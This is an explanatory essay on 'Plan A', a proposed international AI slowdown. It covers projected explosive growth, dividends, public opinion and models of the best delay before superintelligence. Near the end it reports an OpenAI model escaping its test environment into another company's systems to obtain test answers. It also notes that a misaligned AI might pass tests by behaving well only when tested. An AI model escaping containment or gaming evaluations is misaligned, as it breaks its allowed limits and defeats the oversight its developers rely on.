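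Supporters of Plan A call for a slowdown but still expect enormous growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress under Plan A would still be faster than its critics expect without a slowdown, so someone hoping for a cancer cure by 2050 would get one by 2035. This assumes that uncontrolled AI development would be as fast as the AI Futures Project expects. Astral Codex Ten concedes that it would be "wrong about everything" if AI were only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

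### Capability, numbers and daily life

"AI progress" can mean that the best AI gets smarter, that more AIs are at work, or that life changes because of them. An agreement can stop AI from getting smarter while the number of AIs grows rapidly and daily life changes faster every year.

This happens in the scenario after 2035, during the halt at expert level. Kokotajlo describes the AIs as an artificial population that doubles once or twice a year, because that is how fast factories can produce chips and robots. At one point, companies have 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* In hours alone, that equals the labour of 5 billion people working 40 hours a week.

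A limit on AI research could at first increase the number of AIs working for customers, because research and customers compete for the same chips. Kokotajlo objects that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when the world would be better off if they automated those last. He suggests a law requiring them to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, instead of about half. They could then run about 60% more AIs for customers without buying more chips. Hospitals and law firms would see a sudden increase in the supply of AI, even though the rule was meant to slow AI down.

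Daily life can't accelerate as easily, because people still think at the same speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first people would walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. For decision-makers, it would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

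Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An economy growing by 85% a year would grow by about 5% in a month, which is nearly two years' growth at the average rate of the twentieth century.

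Kokotajlo expects social change to lag behind technology for this reason. He expects a smaller lag than human thinking speed alone would suggest, because people would consult AIs that think a hundred times as fast. He predicts that political factions would break up and re-form around new issues, and that ideologies partly devised by AI would replace some existing ones. He calls these predictions hard to make, and they are much vaguer than the economic ones.

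Kokotajlo also thinks that life would change a great deal even if AI capabilities stopped improving today. Businesses have barely begun to explore what existing models can do, and programmers could build much more software on top of them. He guesses that the next 20 years would bring as much change as the internet did. That is plausible, but it wouldn't require explosive growth. The internet changed how people work, shop and argue about politics while rich economies kept growing by a few percent a year. Change after a halt could therefore feel fast without showing up much in economic statistics.

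### How growth could explode without smarter AI

The argument for explosive growth requires only that AI can replace workers and that the supply of AI grows much faster than the human population. Suppose people supply 100 units of labour and AI supplies 1. Human labour stays constant, while AI labour quadruples every year. Output is proportional to total labour, and no AI becomes any smarter.

| Year | AI labour | Total labour | Growth in output | Growth if machines and buildings don't increase | Growth if only people can do a fifth of the work |
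|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 101 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 116 | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 164 | 41% | 23% | 41% |
| 4 | 256 | 356 | 117% | 59% | 117% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 216% | 99% | 40% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,196 | 273% | 120% | 0% |

AI labour grows at a constant rate, but output growth accelerates because AI's share of the workforce rises from 1% to 72% over four years. Once people are a negligible share, total labour grows as fast as AI labour, so output almost quadruples every year.

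MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to research. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. AI adds little to research effort while it does a small share of the thinking, but that effort jumps once AI rivals people.

The simple version of the example assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, which requires robots. It also assumes that the extra workers always have useful work to do, that factories can keep quadrupling the supply of AI, and that everything else production needs grows as fast as labour.

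Economists usually treat output as depending on labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and how productively an economy combines the two. The table's fifth column assumes that capital doesn't grow and that output is proportional to total labour raised to the power 0.6, which is roughly labour's share of income in rich countries. Growth is then about half as fast, but it still passes 50% in the fourth year. In practice AIs and robots would build more machines, which would raise these figures. A shortage of machines could also slow the production of chips and robots, which would lower them.

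The last column deals with work that AI can't do at all. Suppose only people can do a fifth of all work, and the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. For four years this makes no difference, because people whose jobs AI takes can move into the work that still needs them. In the fifth year everyone is already doing that work, so output stops growing at five times what people could produce alone. A few years of rapid growth therefore wouldn't show whether the economy was about to stall or explode.

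Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, since people can often do without one service and buy more of another. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work, which people can keep doing without slowing the economy. In his model, growing compute eventually automates all bottleneck work. Output is then proportional to compute and labour, much as in the simple example, and it grows because compute grows. Wages fall or rise to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

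If AI can do all the bottleneck work, explosive growth is hard to avoid, and the dispute is mostly about whether it can. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth, but it limits its analysis to specialised AI.

The growth models are a weak guide. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* warns that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks may be forcing the result they wanted, and Epoch AI now thinks explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than it previously thought. But its model implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the sum promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Either investors are missing a huge opportunity or the model omits something important.

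### Plan A's figures for the 2030s

In the AI 2040 scenario, real US output grows by about 50% in 2032 according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), but 80,000 Hours puts growth at around 85% in 2032 and 2033. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, reports that growth passes 80% in 2033 and stays there until 2039.

| Period | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
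| World, first 17 centuries AD | 0.1% | 700 years |
| World, 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 140 years |
| World, end of the 19th century | 1.9% | 37 years |
| World, 20th century | 2.8% | 25 years |
| US in Plan A, 2032 | 50% | 21 months |
| US in Plan A, 2033–2039 | Just over 80% | 14 months |

Economic growth in the twentieth century was 28 times as fast as before 1700. Plan A would make it about 30 times as fast again, in a few years rather than a few centuries. The AI Futures Project expects the world economy to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. It grew about 16-fold over the whole twentieth century, and at that pace a 200-fold increase would take 190 years. The historical figures come from *The Economist*, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*.

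These forecasts leave little room for bottlenecks. Hamamoto reports that AIs and robots do about 20% of all labour, by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. If human labour stayed constant, total labour would grow by about 75% a year over those three years. Output in the scenario grows at least that fast, even though many people stop working. The AI Futures Project says it is uncertain about the exact numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy.

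Growth would be even faster if governments did not limit it to about one doubling a year, mainly by capping the production of robots and compute. They limit it because they fear its effects, partly because small differences in growth rates compound. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the US grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years.

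Under the cap, the number of robots and the amount of compute can at most quadruple each year, and companies have to buy permits. In 2032 the US may have 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. Most of the fees fund a dividend for every American adult, which starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, in 2025 dollars. Selling all 80 million permits once would raise about $16 trillion, enough to cover the first year's dividend of about $12 trillion.

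In the scenario, Americans would need the money because only 8% of them still have paid work in 2036 and 2037, according to 80,000 Hours. Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October 2026, gives an employment rate of 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038. The sources may be using different versions of the scenario or different definitions of work, but both have most adults out of work by the late 2030s.

Kokotajlo thinks people would be happy about the abundance. Robots would build new homes, and most goods would become very cheap. Land and other things that nobody can make more of would become more expensive, so a million dollars would not buy everything it buys today. Life would be less comfortable outside the US and China, where the American government would pay adults an average of $1,200 in 2032 and about $9,000 in 2035, less than a hundredth of what it would pay its own citizens that year. The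 authors describe the gap as a concession to political reality. The slowdown could therefore disrupt the work of billions of people as thoroughly as it disrupts Americans' work, and they would receive much less compensation.

### Whether the economy could change that quickly

Richard Ngo, who helped the group improve Plan A, thinks the scenario has AI spreading through the economy too quickly, and he doubts that progress in AI would carry over so readily from one field to another. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible and sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people who, like him, don't. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the economics are unconvincing even for readers who accept the technology.

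Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. They expected energy shortages, chip shortages and data centre construction times to limit growth, and some thought ageing populations and trade wars would cancel part of the gain from AI.

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Several well-known estimates are around 1.5 percentage points a year. In "extreme change", the most dramatic scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Plan A's growth in 2032 alone is higher than that.

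One reason to expect slow adoption is that tests may exaggerate how useful AI is at work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the argument that the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work, which depends heavily on context. AI could then do very well on self-contained programming problems but have a modest effect on actual software projects. Organisations would have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before they saw much benefit, as they did with earlier technologies.

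Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* replies that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did on nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies selling it. Sufficiently capable AI could also handle its own rollout. Companies that bought computers in the 1980s had to hire people to install and maintain them, but a company could tell an AI as good as its best employees to connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff.

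This answers objections about expertise well, but not objections about permission. An AI can write the plan for automating a hospital, but the hospital's board, its insurers and perhaps a legislature still have to accept it. Fast-growing revenue shows that companies are buying AI, but not that they have reorganised around it. *My AI Opinions* itself gives ten years as a naive guess for the delay. If AI reached expert level in 2035 and took ten years to spread, most of the economic effect would come after 2040, when Plan A is supposed to be over.

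The lack of a precedent is a weaker objection than it seems. For most of history, no economy had doubled within a lifetime either, and no economy has ever been able to make workers in factories. But without a precedent, nobody can check the forecast against experience.

Mowshowitz considers slow adoption the strongest criticism of this part of Plan A. He thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but not crazy, and that slow adoption would not hold back growth for long once AI was advanced enough. He also thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower, because they limit AI research to prevent an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had changed much.

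*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives a guess of 30% to 60% annual growth, even under weaker restrictions than the scenario proposes. At 30%, output would still double in less than three years. Growth of either 30% or 85% would be far outside anyone's experience, so the difference hardly matters to how a slowdown would feel. But if AI adds only a percentage point or two to growth, the 2030s under Plan A would feel much like the 2020s, and people might reasonably ask why they had needed an agreement.

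The intermediate case, where AI replaces many workers before it produces much growth, is difficult. The permit fees that fund the dividend are high only because demand for robots and compute is so strong. If demand were weaker, the fees would not raise enough to compensate people who lost their jobs during the slowdown.

### Would voters credit the agreement or blame it?

In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The respondents were judging the pace they could see, and that pace would increase under Plan A. So although the poll looks like strong support for a slowdown, someone who thought AI was moving too fast in 2026 is unlikely to be satisfied in 2032, when the economy would grow by half in a single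 year.

The government would have to argue that things would otherwise have been much worse, which is true in the scenario but impossible to show. Programmers spent years fixing the year-2000 bug, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that it had never been much of a problem. An AI agreement would be even harder to defend, because people would see a great deal happening. Mowshowitz expects most people to hear only a few sentences about Plan A, and Axios has already summarised it as a call to "slow everything down". Voters who had been promised that everything would slow down would have good reason to feel misled.

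It is less clear what dissatisfied voters would ask for. They might decide that the agreement was a sham and that their country should leave it, or they might demand stricter limits, which would lengthen the delay. The poll is slight evidence for the second possibility, since so few people want AI to develop faster, but its questions did not cover an agreement with China. A candidate could also attack the deal over foreign inspectors or lost jobs, without mentioning the speed of AI.

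Voters might also have a reason to like the agreement. In the scenario, the first dividend arrives in 2032, a presidential election year, and *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that it would reduce some of the main political risks. The same review expects the parties to fight over the cap on robots, with Democrats wanting a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to create wealth. But that cap mainly limits the economy. Most of the delay to superintelligence comes from the limits on AI research and the ceiling on capability. Few voters would notice these, so a government could quietly loosen them while everyone argued about robots, or keep them in place with little opposition.

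Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on signs that AI has become dangerous, and take slowing down more seriously if enough of those signs appear. One of his examples is unemployment above 25%. Such a threshold could help get an agreement signed, but it would be a poor test of whether the agreement was working, because under Plan A far more than a quarter of Americans lose their jobs even when the slowdown goes exactly to plan.

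A test based on the capability of the best AI would suit Plan A better, because that is what the agreement restrains. Research transparency would let anyone look up which training runs and methods regulators had refused. That would give voters some evidence that AI would have advanced faster without the agreement, though it might do little to persuade someone who had just lost a job.

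## Whether more delay is better

Governments could delay superintelligence by ten years and still leave people no safer when it arrived. One of Plan A's authors has therefore estimated the chance of a great future with and without a slowdown.

| Course of events | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown, run well along the lines of Plan A | 95% |
| Ten-year uniform slowdown, enforced by harsh compute caps | 50% |
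| No slowdown | 20% |

In the uniform slowdown, regulators can't tell safety research from other AI research, so the caps slow both. On these figures, slowing down at all adds 30 percentage points, and doing it well adds another 45.

The estimates are one person's judgement, and they assume that both slowdowns last the full ten years. If Plan A had a 50% chance of collapsing, and a collapse reduced the chance of a great future to the 20% estimated for no slowdown, the overall chance would be 57.5% instead of 95%. It would be lower still if a compute overhang made the intelligence explosion after the collapse more dangerous.

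Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, a risk that 80,000 Hours likens to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". His colleague's 95% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it assumes that governments carry out the plan well and avoid the regulatory mistakes Kokotajlo fears most. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so his figures also imply that the plan has a large benefit. But these are personal judgements too, and both sets of estimates come from people who helped write the plan.

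### The first year and the tenth

A ten-year delay may not be ten times as valuable as a one-year delay. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the risk falls quickly at the start and slowly later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and each year of work removes a fifth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and the tenth by only 1.3.

Alignment might instead require a fixed amount of work and bring little benefit until that work is finished. If the work takes eight years, almost all the benefit of an eight-year slowdown comes from its final year.

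Nobody knows how much work is necessary. Kokotajlo describes a wide range of opinion, from people who see no serious problem to people who would slow down for a few months. He thinks the work would probably take more than a year. Suppose the time needed is equally likely to fall within any doubling between one month and 100 years. A one-year slowdown would then have a 35% chance of being long enough, and a ten-year slowdown would have about a two-thirds chance. The first year would add about as much to that chance as the next nine years, or the ninety after that. So each extra year can help less than the one before, even if success is all or nothing.

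In an online debate with advocates of a halt, a supporter of Plan A said colleagues were trying to survey researchers on how the chance of alignment success varies with years of lead time. They planned to ask the thinkers they most respected, whose views may not be typical, and the results do not seem to be public. The supporter expected years or decades of lead time to be substantially better than none.

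### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

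Ten years of delay would lead to fewer than 620 million extra deaths, though, even if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do, because under Plan A expert-level AI could do a great deal of medical research from about 2035. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if superintelligence were delayed until 2100, people would probably have conquered ageing by then. Bostrom is less hopeful about quick gains from weaker AI, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Halting AI at today's level would give up more of these benefits than Plan A would.

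Delay also harms some people more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence, and some of them won't live long enough for the odds to improve. Bostrom concludes that they should generally prefer an earlier arrival of superintelligence than people who are young and comfortable. Age doesn't determine people's opinions, however. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is worried about dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65.

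Other dangers accumulate during a delay, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The best time to end the delay is when another year would add more risk from these dangers than it removed from AI. Astral Codex Ten instead says the world has waited too long once the falling risk from AI meets the rising risk from other sources, which it expects to take decades. The best time to stop could be much earlier or later than that.

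A pause that came before AI was dangerous could also waste political will, because people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. An international ban has no natural end. Of the ways to pause, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

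### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and that an aligned superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, building it now raises life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

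People can also wait while the technology gets safer. Bostrom's formula for the wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ (2.5%) before superintelligence and m₁ (0.07%) afterwards. The table shows the best wait for several combinations of risk and progress. The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%.

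| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, researchers soon reduce it enough that further delay isn't worthwhile. If it hardly falls at all, waiting usually reduces it too little to justify the delay.

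These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. The rate will rise as the people now alive get older, though it should stay far below 2.5% for the next decade. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait at a death rate of 0.75–0.85% is ten or eleven years, not eight months. So the simple model can support a slowdown of the same length as Plan A's.

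Bostrom also tries more complicated versions. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the optimal wait, unless life after superintelligence would be so good that people become impatient to reach it. The wait is also longer if people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it.

In the version of Bostrom's analysis closest to Plan A, safety improves fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some cases developers should hurry to build the deployable system. His slogan is "swift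 to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also pauses once AI is very capable, but it deliberately takes about five years longer to reach that point.

The short pauses follow largely from the assumption that most safety gains come early, for which there is little evidence. Bostrom's treatment of testing is also optimistic. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails four tests in five. But a misaligned AI that behaved well only during tests might pass every time.

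In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. In 2003, he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future generations, if the delays reduce the risk of extinction. One critic points out that maximising average life expectancy would also favour killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the online version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date.

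### How much safer another year must make AI

The same model gives the reduction in risk that would justify each year of delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and 2.5% of people die every year. If development waits a year, those people lose their chance of a much longer life, but there is a 20% chance that they would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the expected loss is 2 percentage points. The extra year of ordinary life offsets a little of this. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1.9 points, to about 18.1%. At today's death rate, a reduction of half a point is enough.

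For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the drawback of each year of delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that chance against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

Further delay also carries a risk if the agreement might collapse. Suppose AI that is 80% likely to be safe is ready under a deal, and a collapse would reduce that chance to 20%, the same as with no slowdown. At the 6.7% yearly risk of collapse calculated earlier, the risk of collapse during another year of waiting lowers the chance of safe AI by 6.7% of the 60-point difference, or about 4 percentage points.

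| Yearly cost of waiting | Fall in AI risk needed to offset it, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die | 1.9 points |
| 0.75% of people die | 0.5 points |
| 0.2% chance of another permanent catastrophe (illustrative) | 0.2 points |
| 6.7% chance that the agreement collapses | 4 points |

The chance that the agreement collapses is by far the largest of these drawbacks. If each year of work removed a fifth of the remaining risk of catastrophe, another year would lower a 20% risk by 4 points, just enough to offset the chance of collapse. Governments would then do best to go ahead at a 20% risk. If the yearly chance of collapse were 2%, they should wait until the risk had fallen to about 7%. A more durable agreement would therefore let governments insist on safer AI before going ahead.

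If the initial risk is 50%, a ten-year delay as a whole has to reduce it to 47% at today's death rate, or to 37% at Bostrom's, to justify the deaths in the meantime. The Plan A author's estimates easily meet both requirements. If the initial risk is 20%, the delay has to reduce it to about 15% at today's death rate. At Bostrom's rate, even eliminating the risk would not justify a ten-year delay.

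### Whether wealth is worth the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called gamma.

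| Gamma | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and twice the life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is about 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by about the same amount, so enormous wealth can justify enormous risks. At 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who are already comfortable gain little from unlimited wealth but much more from living to 200 instead of 100. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they may accept larger risks than rich people.

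In Bostrom's model, too, high risks are worth taking mainly because people would live longer. If AI weaker than superintelligence could provide most of the medical progress, much of this argument for hurrying would disappear. For gamma of 2 or more, the remaining economic gains would then justify a risk of only a few percent.

Jones doesn't calculate how long to wait, because the model in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by delaying it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include the option of a pause, but in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. The corrected version shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

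### If no explosion is coming

Some critics expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and never to cause an intelligence explosion. On their view, an agreement would add little or no safety, because it would prevent something that was not going to happen, and it would still hold back useful technology. In a debate about Plan A at Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that if governments had stopped AI development a decade ago, there would be no AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has greatly helped medical research. Another replied that governments could exempt such narrow systems. But AlphaFold uses the same kind of neural networks as more general AI, so it might have been hard to tell in advance which systems to exempt.

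The critics' best argument is that restricting who may build advanced AI concentrates the market and gives governments more control. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that measures against superintelligence can therefore make more ordinary dangers worse. If the main dangers are inequality, surveillance and attacks on democracy, people may be safer when powerful AI is widely available. The essay doubts that a compromise would work, because an agreement meant to prevent an unlikely disaster would make the likelier harms worse. Enforcement might also involve raids on people wrongly suspected of hiding chips.

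Plan A's transparency and wide diffusion are meant to limit this concentration. But the plan also bans new advanced open-weight models and gives governments the final say over what companies may build, so it only partly addresses the objection.

The economic cost alone would be easier to justify. Suppose AI would have added 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and the agreement prevented all of it for ten years. The lost output would equal about 70% of one year's GDP, plus whatever the economy lost while it caught up. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The agreement would therefore be worth its economic cost if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about one percentage point.

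This argument doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. But someone can accept this and still oppose the agreement because they think it would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, or because they give great weight to the loss of freedom.

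One sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%, but those signs might appear only after an explosion had begun. The reader would also be persuaded by an AI that escaped its developers' control and secretly copied itself elsewhere. Part of this has since happened. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers. Kokotajlo thinks it was probably just trying to get a high score, so the incident is better evidence that developers can lose control of AI than that an explosion is coming.

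The philosopher Toby Ord takes a position between the two sides. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks AI self-improvement might not work and that transformative AI is probably a decade away, but he warns that uncertainty doesn't justify carrying on as usual.

Greenblatt has suggested an agreement that would restrict AI only once research began to accelerate sharply. Such an agreement would do much less harm if the sceptics turned out to be right. Governments would still have to set up the monitoring beforehand, so the worry about state power would remain.
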